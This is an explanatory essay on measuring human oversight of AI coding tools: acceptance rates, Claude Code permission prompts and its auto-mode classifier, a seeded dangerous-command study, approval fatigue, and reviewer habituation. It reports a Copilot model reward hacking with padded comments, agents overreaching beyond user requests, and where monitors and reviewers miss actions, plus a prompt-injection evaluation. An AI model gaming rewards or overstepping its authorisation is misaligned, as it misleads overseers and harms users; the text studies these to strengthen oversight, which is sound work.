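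GitHub evaluates each candidate model in three stages. First, it tests the model offline by inserting its suggestions into existing projects and checking whether the code builds and passes the projects' tests. A separate language model also grades the suggestions for quality, relevance and helpfulness, because code that runs may still be unsuitable. Next, GitHub's own developers and partners use the model in their daily work and give feedback on things like readability and trust. Finally, GitHub runs an A/B test, giving some users the new model while others keep the old one. It releases the model only if the improvements are statistically significant.

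This order makes sense because the offline tests measure correctness directly before users' acceptances are considered. Cursor, a rival programming tool, uses acceptances more directly by training its completion model on them.

The new measures can still be gamed. GitHub used reinforcement learning to train the model, which rewards outputs that score well. An early version learned to write longer completions filled with unnecessary comments, which are notes that explain the code but don't affect how it runs. GitHub called this reward hacking and penalized unnecessary comments.

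Retained characters alone might not have revealed the fault. Suppose the model in the table added a 40-character comment to each of its 40-character suggestions, and developers then accepted 28% of the suggestions and still kept 80% of the text. Retained characters would rise from 960 to 1,792, even though retained code would fall to 896 characters.

Results for a related feature show why the number of suggestions also matters. Copilot's "next edit suggestions" propose changes to existing code, including lines away from the cursor. GitHub published A/B results for three releases in 2025, each compared with the version then in use. If GitHub calculated the acceptance rate in the usual way, multiplying the first two columns gives the change in the number accepted:

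| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

In May the acceptance rate rose by almost a quarter, but developers accepted no more suggestions than before. The rate rose because Copilot showed fewer unwanted suggestions, as users had asked. Developers also hid suggestions 20% less often in May and about 26% less often in November. Fewer interruptions benefit developers, but a manager who saw only the acceptance rate might wrongly conclude that Copilot was contributing more code.

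### Why speed matters

Code completion has to keep pace with typing. A person who types 60 words a minute presses about five keys a second, or one every 200 milliseconds. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (2024) explains that in Meta's completion tool, each new keystroke or cursor movement invalidates the pending suggestion. Developers therefore see fewer suggestions when the tool responds slowly. Long suggestions are the most likely to be lost because Meta's model could take more than two seconds to generate them.

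*AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reports that Meta's developers were content to wait 300 to 500 milliseconds but not more than a second, and that their acceptance rate fell as latency rose. GitHub has aimed for faster responses, and Cheney gives an average of under 200 milliseconds in *How GitHub Copilot Serves 400 Million Completion Requests a Day*.

A suggestion can also arrive too soon and interrupt someone who is still typing. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares a configuration that deliberately waited 200 milliseconds with one that had no delay. It also describes a test that displayed the immediately useful part of a response while the rest was still arriving. Users accepted more suggestions as a result, although neither measure of latency changed significantly.

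Latency does not measure whether the code is correct. GitHub gives an example in which a model wrote "dataet" instead of "dataset", an error that faster servers would not fix. But Meta's experience suggests that speed can raise the acceptance rate, so part of GitHub's 12% gain may have come from the 35% cut in latency rather than from better suggestions. A company that wants to know whether the code improved needs test results and later defect records.

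### Acceptance when agents write the code

With code completion, a person writes the program and the AI suggests the next few lines. A shrinking share of programming works this way. According to *Vibe Coding*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approved. An agent can edit many files in response to one request, and the developer may never press Tab to accept a suggestion.

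GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* explains that Copilot's agent doesn't follow the sequence of suggestion and acceptance. In GitHub's sample report, the agent made 345 recorded edits, adding 2,342 lines and deleting 947, with zero acceptances. The log has no acceptance event for these edits, so the zero doesn't mean developers rejected them.

Companies that analyse the raw data can easily misread the acceptance rate. GitHub calculates the rate for completions by dividing acceptance events by code-generation events. Suppose a team accepts 300 of 1,000 completions, a rate of 30%, and then starts using an agent that makes 345 edits. If an analyst applies the formula to all of the team's activity, the rate falls to 300 out of 1,345, or 22%, although the developers treat completions exactly as before. The analyst should calculate the rate for completions alone, as GitHub's dashboard does.

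The acceptance rate is still useful within those limits. It shows whether completions appear at convenient moments and fit what the developer was about to write. It can help GitHub compare two versions of a model that show similar numbers of suggestions of similar length, and a sudden drop can alert a company to a faulty update. GitHub also tells managers that a rising rate suggests "increasing trust and usefulness". But trust is only healthy if developers still notice wrong suggestions, and Hutchison's students who accepted the most suggestions were the least likely to notice the wrong ones.

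For an agent's work, the nearest equivalent to accepting a suggestion is merging a pull request, which adds the proposed change to the shared code. GitHub now reports the number of merged pull requests and the median time to merge alongside the acceptance rate. A merge can include hundreds of lines, so the decision matters far more than pressing Tab to accept a suggestion. But a short time to merge is as ambiguous as a high acceptance rate.

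## Claude Code and the approval of commands

While writing the code for a pull request, a coding agent also runs commands, installs software and moves or deletes files. Some of these actions leave no trace in the finished code, so a colleague who reads every changed line won't discover, for example, that the agent deleted a folder of backups. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) therefore separates reviewing an agent's code from approving its actions. It notes that researchers know little about whether developers who review code carefully are also careful when approving actions.

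Anthropic has published detailed figures on how users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve actions. It has also run a large seeded test, in which a known dangerous command appeared among routine ones.

### The permission prompt

In Manual mode, Claude Code can read project files without approval, but it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or use the network. The user sees the proposed command and can allow it once, refuse it, or choose "don't ask again" to allow similar commands in future. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex also distinguish one-off approvals from broader permissions.

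Users can also ask for a plan first. In plan mode, Claude reads the project and writes a proposal, but normally can't edit the source code until the user approves. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user can approve the plan and let Claude carry on alone, approve it but check each edit, or choose "No, keep planning" and tell Claude what to change.

Manual mode was the usual starting mode until August 2026, when Anthropic began moving users to auto mode. In auto mode a second AI model, the classifier, reviews potentially risky actions in the user's place and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond the user's request. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In current versions, auto mode is the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions.

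### Commands and plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. Users may have become less careful, newer models may have proposed fewer objectionable commands, or both.

Anthropic suspects that many users click through prompts by reflex, though it grants that most of the commands are probably safe and routine. As the example of 1,000 proposed actions showed, the approval rate alone can't show how many approvals are reflexive. But users refuse plans 13 times as often as commands, which rules out the explanation that they are simply reluctant to refuse Claude Code.

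One reason may be that plans are easier to judge. A plan describes the agent's proposed steps in ordinary language, so users can compare them with what they wanted. A command can be obscure even to a programmer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports about agents and files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the file to run. In 31 of the reports, users approved an action without enough information, typically because the prompt showed the command but not its effect on their files.

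Rejecting a plan also means something different from refusing a command. Many of the rejected plans were probably not dangerous, since users choose "No, keep planning" to ask for a revision, such as using the existing login page instead of building a new one. Refusing a command delays work that is already under way. Users also review plans less often, usually at the start of a task while they are thinking about the goal, whereas they may have to answer dozens or hundreds of command prompts a day. Anyone who switches on plan mode has already chosen to review a proposal.

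The 39%, like the 3%, is therefore not a catch rate. But the contrast shows that an approval rate depends strongly on what a company asks people to approve. Suppose two teams both reject 3% of commands and 39% of plans. One team reviews 90 commands and 10 plans, and approves 93% of the total. The other reviews 50 of each and approves 79%. A manager who saw only the combined rates would think the second team much stricter, although both teams reject commands and plans at the same rates.

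### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar prompts. Unlike automation bias, it can affect people who don't trust the machine at all. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the programming tool Cursor, observe that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

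Adding approval prompts can therefore weaken oversight. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two systems that guard the same coding agent. One sends a person five actions a day to review, and the other sends 500. The reviewer with five has time to read them all. The reviewer with 500 is tired and used to clicking "Approve" by the three-hundredth harmless request, so a harmful action late in the day is likely to get through. The paper treats human attention as a limited resource that the system has to use where it matters most.

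In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and Anthropic found many of these rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports. Users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

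These choices affect the 97% figure, which covers only the prompts that users still see. If users write rules for the safest commands, the remaining prompts are riskier on average and the approval rate should fall. If the most impatient users switch prompts off, the rate reflects only the more patient users who remain. A company should therefore report the approval rate together with the share of actions that nobody saw.

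Rules written in advance may also protect users less than prompts do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares the two in a preregistered experiment, with the main analysis fixed in advance. Overreach means an action beyond what the user authorised. In the initial randomised sample, people who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who answered prompts as they arose. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 10 to 40 points, partly because only 16 people in that sample wrote rules.

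### Experienced users

Automatic approval may be less worrying if users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found some evidence of this. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

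Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when it needs redirecting. On this view, good oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, and requiring people to approve every action would slow them down without necessarily making anything safer. The argument suits programming, where developers can test the result and usually restore an earlier version.

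The data support this interpretation only in part. Both trends are averages for users with a given amount of experience, so they don't show that the people who stopped approving actions are the ones who interrupt. Most interruptions also don't clearly involve a mistake. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions and found that 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% occurred because the user had received enough help. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The Decoder, a technology news site, played down the increase, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often."

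A user can stop a long series of edits halfway through, but has no time to interrupt a deletion that takes a fraction of a second. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible. If that estimate is roughly right, a company could require advance approval for those actions and let people supervise most of the others as they happen.

### One dangerous command per tester

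Anthropic measured the catch rate directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom it hired through a research firm. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the displayed text had changed.

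Just 143 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in this table follow from those totals:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
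| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check on the classifier. If a tester and the classifier had both reviewed every command, and either could have stopped it, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers refused only about 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed.

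Testers also did worse as the session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. This pattern fits approval fatigue, though Anthropic's article doesn't state whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would account for some of the drop. Fatigue can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands that came early. Many must have been inattentive from the start, or unable to tell what the command would do.

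A catch rate should also be read alongside the number of needless refusals, which Anthropic doesn't report for this study. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, or about 40. The classifier evidently doesn't reach a high catch rate by blocking everything.

### How many seeded items a company needs

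The size of Anthropic's study makes its estimate fairly precise. If a company plants n items and its reviewers catch a share p of them, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.136 and n = 1,053, that is about two percentage points. The formula is unreliable for small samples, so the intervals below use a refinement called the Wilson interval:

| Items planted | Items caught | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
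|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| 200 | 27 | 13.5% | 9% to 19% |
| 1,053 | 143 | 13.6% | 11.6% to 15.8% |

A team that catches three of 20 planted commands might be as inattentive as Anthropic's testers were after 50 prompts, or it might catch more than a third of dangerous commands in the long run. A team with a true catch rate of 13.6% has about a 5% chance of catching none of the 20. Chance could also easily explain why one team caught five and another caught two, so ranking the first above the second would be a mistake.

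The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of planted commands, so halving it takes four times as many. A company that expects a catch rate near 14% and wants a margin of five points needs about 180. If ten developers each answer 100 prompts a day and the company replaces one prompt in 500 with a planted command, they will see two a day, and the test will take 90 working days. The company could plant more, but developers who see planted commands often may start looking for them, and the result would no longer describe their normal behaviour.

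The calculation also assumes that the results are independent. That was reasonable in Anthropic's study, where each tester saw one dangerous command. If two developers answer all 20 planted prompts in a company's test, the result mostly describes those two developers, and the uncertainty about the rest of the team is even greater than the table shows.

Airport security offers an example of continuous seeded testing. During routine screening, threat image projection software inserts fictitious images of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags. After the screener responds, a message says either that the threat was artificial or that the screener missed it. Real bombs are so rare that most screeners would otherwise never see one at work, and their supervisors would have no catch rate to measure. Continuous testing gives screeners regular practice and lets supervisors combine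 months of results instead of judging somebody on a handful. Screeners can learn to recognise the images, so the airport has to keep adding new ones. A company could test the approval of agents' commands in the same way, provided that the planted commands can't run.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and auto mode lets customers leave the agent working for longer. In the announcement that contains the study, Anthropic also tells business customers that those who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. The study was blind, which counts in its favour, but no outside group has repeated it.

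The test environment may have made the testers look worse than working developers. They were not handling their own code, had nothing to lose, and may have assumed, correctly, that no command could do any damage. Developers who know a project are also better able to notice a command that threatens it. However, the test should have been made easier by the fact that the planted commands were clearly dangerous and that people tend to take more care when they know somebody is evaluating them.

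Clear danger probably helped the classifier as well. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. It missed 17% of them, or about nine, though with so few cases the 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a developer who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. An attentive developer has an advantage in such cases because they know what they meant.

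People also did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants who answered prompts as they arose approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40.3%, and so stopped nearly 60%. The actions were different, and each participant faced seven of them instead of one, which may have kept people alert. A company therefore can't use Anthropic's 13.6% as the catch rate of its own staff, although this result doesn't refute that figure.

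Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence than its experiment. The comparison included only sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

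These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of each mode's sessions the system flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the system flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. At Anthropic's rates, 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Auto mode would then look safer among flagged sessions even though it had more sessions with serious harm overall.

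Users also chose the mode themselves. If they kept Manual mode for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises, manual approval would look worse than it is. An experiment that assigned the mode at random and counted harm in all sessions would avoid both problems.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that auto mode is better than asking people to approve action after action. But he isn't convinced that auto mode is safe enough, and points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. He worries most about prompt injection, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to evaluate this risk, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode.

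That is a strong result, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. The number of attempts also somewhat overstates the evidence, because the evaluators tried each of 72 scenarios ten times on different models or runs, and repeated attempts resemble each other. Even with no successes in 72 independent scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as about 4%. Willison would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach, so that a wrong approval does little damage whether it comes from a person or a classifier.

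### Personal review of high-stakes changes

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and its documentation warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety. Such review may be more reliable in auto mode than it was in a study where people missed six out of seven dangerous commands. The testers saw the dangerous command among a stream of routine ones, whereas a developer in auto mode can save their attention for a few important decisions. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who already checks every action carefully.

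Anthropic's study didn't include a group without routine prompts, so we don't know whether people check carefully once those prompts are gone. The 17% catch rate early in the session is a reason to doubt that they do. A company could test this by planting harmless test items among its high-stakes approvals, but if it has few such approvals, collecting enough results will take a long time.

Some customers already divide the work in this way, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when a session affects production infrastructure. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

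Another team at Gusto found that the classifier had blocked at least one action in about 10% of the team's sessions since mid-May. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But a blocking rate, like an approval rate, doesn't show whether the decisions were correct. Gusto would have to examine samples of blocked and allowed actions to learn how accurate the classifier is.

### Showing the consequence of an action

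Careful review also requires an approval prompt that contains the relevant facts. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and later asks for permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor. Even an attentive reviewer may approve, because the recipient is correct, the file name looks harmless, and the prompt doesn't show the earlier step that put the full rows in the file.

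*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of case to test four prompts. The first showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but connected them to state the consequence: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and the agent would now send it to the auditor. It didn't state whether this broke the user's rule.

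The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and showed each prompt to 20 of them. Every participant made 12 decisions, half about unsafe actions and half about legitimate ones.

| Prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
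| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half between the first prompt and the last. Most of the drop came from the added information in the log, which alone cut the rate from 55.0% to 32.5%. The consequence statement lowered the rate further, but that effect is uncertain. After adjustment for differences such as task type, the reduction compared with the log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. With the statement, participants also decided about five seconds faster than with the log, so in this comparison shorter review time went with fewer unsafe approvals.

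The approval rate for legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%. This drop matters less when half of all requests are unsafe than in ordinary work, where harmful requests are much rarer. If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and the rates in the table still apply, the consequence statement would stop about three more harmful actions than the short description, but cause about 58 more needless refusals. If the median times are typical, review would also take nearly five hours longer. The extra refusals and review time may be justified for changes to a live database, but not for routine edits that a developer can undo.

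*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in the approval prompt whether the user could recover from the action. A reviewer could then spend more time on a permanent deletion than on a change that takes one click to reverse.

Hossain and colleagues point out that the rates in the table might not apply to a company. The participants were volunteers from social media, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Professionals who rarely see an unsafe request may behave differently. The analysis was also exploratory. The statement gave no advantage over the log when a violation depended on several steps in sequence. Participants with either prompt approved 7 of 30 such actions.

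The statements in the experiment were also always correct. A real system would have to work out the consequence from its own records. In a separate test, the researchers' version failed to identify 13 of 120 violations, reporting seven as allowed and six as unknown. A reviewer who relied on a reassuring but wrong summary would be showing automation bias. Hossain and colleagues therefore propose giving reviewers some deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries and measuring how many they catch.

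## Reviewers of AI-written code on GitHub

Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. A similar decline could happen more slowly in code review, where one person may review an agent's pull requests for months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of habituation, in which reviewers examine an agent's work less after repeatedly approving it without trouble.

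The study uses AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that AI coding agents submitted to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). The dataset covers about seven months, ending in July 2025. The researchers selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. They submitted 11,429 reviews in total, with a median of 17 per person.

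### Two measures of one trend

The first comparison splits each reviewer's reviews by date into an earlier and a later half. Reviewers approved in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones. Comparing reviewers with their own earlier behaviour rules out the possibility that the rate rose only because strict reviewers left and lenient ones joined.

The second comparison divides each reviewer's history into tenths and pools everyone's first tenth, everyone's second tenth and so on. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, an increase of 14.5 percentage points instead of 6.7.

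| Part of each reviewer's history | Approved | Requested changes | Only commented |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tenth | 27.9% | 11.2% | 60.9% |
| First five tenths, averaged | 29.3% | 8.9% | 61.8% |
| Last five tenths, averaged | 36.7% | 6.7% | 56.6% |
| Last tenth | 42.4% | 5.6% | 52.0% |

The averages in the middle rows are close to the early and late figures. Both rises therefore reflect the same trend, but the larger one compares its two ends, while the smaller one averages the ends with everything between them. A company comparing its own reviewers with this study should use the same method, or it may mistake a difference in calculation for one in how reviewers behave.

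Both figures give more weight to people who review a lot. When every reviewer counts equally, the rate rises from 30.5% to 36.6%, so a few busy people don't explain the trend. But only 52% of reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so and 20% didn't change.

### Why 30% approval doesn't mean 70% rejection

A GitHub reviewer can approve a pull request, request changes or comment, and each submission counts as a review. If a reviewer comments twice, requests changes once and then approves, the approval rate is 25%, even though the pull request succeeded. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that project maintainers merged 69.3% of the 7,156 closed pull requests it examined from the same dataset, all of which had received at least one review or comment.

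Excluding reviews that only commented, approvals rose from 71% of decisions in the first tenth to 88% in the last, so reviewers did become less likely to ask for changes. But the overall approval rate, which includes those comments, also rises when a reviewer needs fewer rounds of discussion. If the reviewer in the example later comments only once before approving, the rate doubles to 50%, even though the final result is the same.

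Something like this may have happened with GitHub Copilot's agent. Approval rose most among its reviewers, by 9.1 points, but Pinna and colleagues found no clear upward trend in the share of its pull requests that maintainers merged. Shorter discussions could mean better code or less scrutiny. The merge rate can't show which, because *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, found that merging doesn't reliably reflect code quality.

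### Fewer comments and longer waits

Reviewers also wrote fewer inline comments, which are attached to particular lines of code. The average fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. Reviewers whose approval rates rose more tended to have larger drops in comments, with a correlation of −0.56. Yu and colleagues treat this as evidence of declining effort, but part of the correlation may arise because a comment-only review must contain a comment, while an approval doesn't need one.

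Comments are also an imperfect sign that a person has inspected the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) classified people's comments on agents' pull requests in the same dataset and found that about 28% were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed test. A reviewer who learns to give one clear instruction instead of three will leave fewer comments while still reading as much of the code.

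*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead author, weakens the case that reviewers' effort declined. It found the same rise in approval, and reviewers wrote fewer comments, but those comments were as long, as varied and as technically specific as before. The average comment had 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last.

The median time from when the agent opened a pull request to the review rose from 3.9 hours in the early halves to 13.5 hours in the late ones. This includes time in the queue as well as active review, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers took more care. Suppose an early pull request waits 3 hours 40 minutes before a reviewer reads it for 14 minutes, and a later one waits 13 hours 25 minutes before a reviewer reads it for five. The recorded time more than triples, even though the reading time falls by almost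 two-thirds. If a pull request goes through several rounds, the time to a later review also includes the earlier rounds.

Yu and colleagues conclude that reviewers' queues grew while active inspection shrank. They inferred the second part from the comments, because the dataset doesn't record active review time, which Meta calls Eyeball Time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized software company, splits the total time into the wait for the first human review and the time from that review to the merge or closure. This split helps only a little, because the second interval still includes hours when the reviewer is waiting for the author to reply.

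### Was it only agents' code?

The researchers ran two further checks to rule out simpler explanations. The typical size of agents' pull requests stayed flat, so shorter changes don't explain the rise in approvals. They also collected reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025 the approval rate was 37.8% for human-written code and 30.7% for agents' code. By June the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents' code. If reviewers had become more lenient in general, both rates should have risen.

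The size check is sound but limited, since a short change can still be difficult. The comparison with human-written code is weaker. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* reports no clear trend in the human rate, rather than a fall. The mix of agents also changed. According to Pinna and colleagues, Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor enter the dataset only in May 2025, so the January figure mostly describes one agent, Devin. Copilot's reviewers, the largest group, had about eleven weeks of experience rather than the "seven months".

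Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of the passage of time by estimating both for each reviewer, and found that experience mattered more. But a reviewer's count of reviews always rises as time passes, so the two effects are hard to tell apart.

### Earned trust, workload or habituation

The study considers three reasons why reviewers might approve more. They may have good evidence that the code is sound (earned trust), they may have too many pull requests to examine each one properly (workload), or they may have stopped looking closely even when they have time (habituation).

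| | Earned trust | Workload | Habituation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| Comments per review | Fall if the code improves | Fall | Fall |
| Queue time | No change expected | Rises | No change expected |
| If the workload drops | No change expected | Scrutiny recovers | Scrutiny stays low |
| Problems in approved code | No increase | Increase when reviewers are busy | Increase with experience |

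Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload. They argue that reviewers with earned trust would approve more but inspect the code as thoroughly as before, and so would not comment less. That doesn't follow if the code improved, because better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. Suppose reviewers write one comment for each problem they find:

| | Problems per pull request | Share found | Comments | Problems missed |
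|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1.25 | 80% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Later, with better code | 1.00 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Later, with a less careful reviewer | 1.25 | 64% | 0.80 | 0.45 |

Comments fall by 20% in both later cases. In one, the reviewer is just as careful and fewer problems get through. In the other, the number of missed problems nearly doubles. The two cases look the same in the review log because it doesn't show how many problems the code contained. All the main agents received updates during 2025, so their code could plausibly have improved, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct measure of quality over time.

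### What other studies found

In June 2025, the technology chief of the company that He and colleagues studied set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, pull requests had roughly tripled but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This is good evidence that a heavier workload can lower the number of comments per review, because people spread the same amount of careful work over more pull requests.

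The rate of reverted changes didn't rise at that company, and a rough measure of later bug fixes showed no sign of trouble. This is some evidence that code quality held up, but not necessarily that human reviewers did their job well, because automated reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests by the end and may have caught what people missed.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar decline in open-source AI projects. By mid-2026, human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with detectable AI use and to 46% for the rest. Habituation to agents can't easily explain the fall in the second group, unless AI also wrote much of that code undetected. Regular contributors were submitting far more code, so workload is again a plausible cause.

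*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of merged agent pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the human level of about 14% by early 2026. The paper describes this trend as the opposite of habituation. Both findings can be true, because this one concerns whether anybody reviews a pull request and the other concerns how readily an experienced reviewer approves it. A project could start requiring a review of every agent's change and still get quicker approvals from the same few people.

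Agarwal and colleagues also show that such trends can depend on who counts as an independent reviewer. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

Reviewers mostly don't report becoming less careful with AI-written code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 62.5% of respondents said they check AI-written pull requests more deeply, for instance by running the code. Respondents in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported trusting such code less at first than human-written code, but doing broadly similar technical checks on both. These answers are weak evidence against habituation, because people may describe how they intend to review more accurately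 than how they actually review after many repetitions.

### Measuring whether the trust was earned

Later fixes are a partial test of whether reviewers were right to trust the code they approved. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed merged pull requests from the more popular projects in AIDev for 30 days. In that time, 3.7% of agents' pull requests and 2.3% of people's needed a fix that the researchers could verify. Within the same projects, the odds of needing such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). These results don't justify approving agents' code more easily than human-written code.

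Whether reviewers should place more trust in AI-written code may depend on the agent and the measure. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that maintainers reverted Codex's pull requests at about half the human rate and Devin's at about 1.3 times the human rate. On this measure, more trust in Codex could be justified, but more trust in Devin was not.

These results don't show whether fixes became more common as reviewers gained experience, but linking the two datasets could. Detecting a rise in the fix rate from 4% to 6% would take roughly 1,900 approvals in each half, and the 400 reviewers gave about 3,800 in total, so there might be just enough data.

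Even then, the fix rate could stay steady while reviewers became less careful, if the agents were also improving. A better test would be to have new reviewers check a random sample of early and late pull requests in their original state, without knowing the dates or the first reviewer's decision. Their findings would show how many problems the code contained and what share the first reviewer had caught.

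### Rotation, audits and personal trends

Yu and colleagues suggest three remedies but tested none of them. The first is to rotate reviewers so that nobody handles too many of an agent's pull requests. This could help against habituation, but it wouldn't reduce the team's workload, because the number of changes to review stays the same. It also loses knowledge of the project and any trust that reviewers have rightly earned. The median reviewer in the study had only 17 reviews, so rotation might also have to be frequent.

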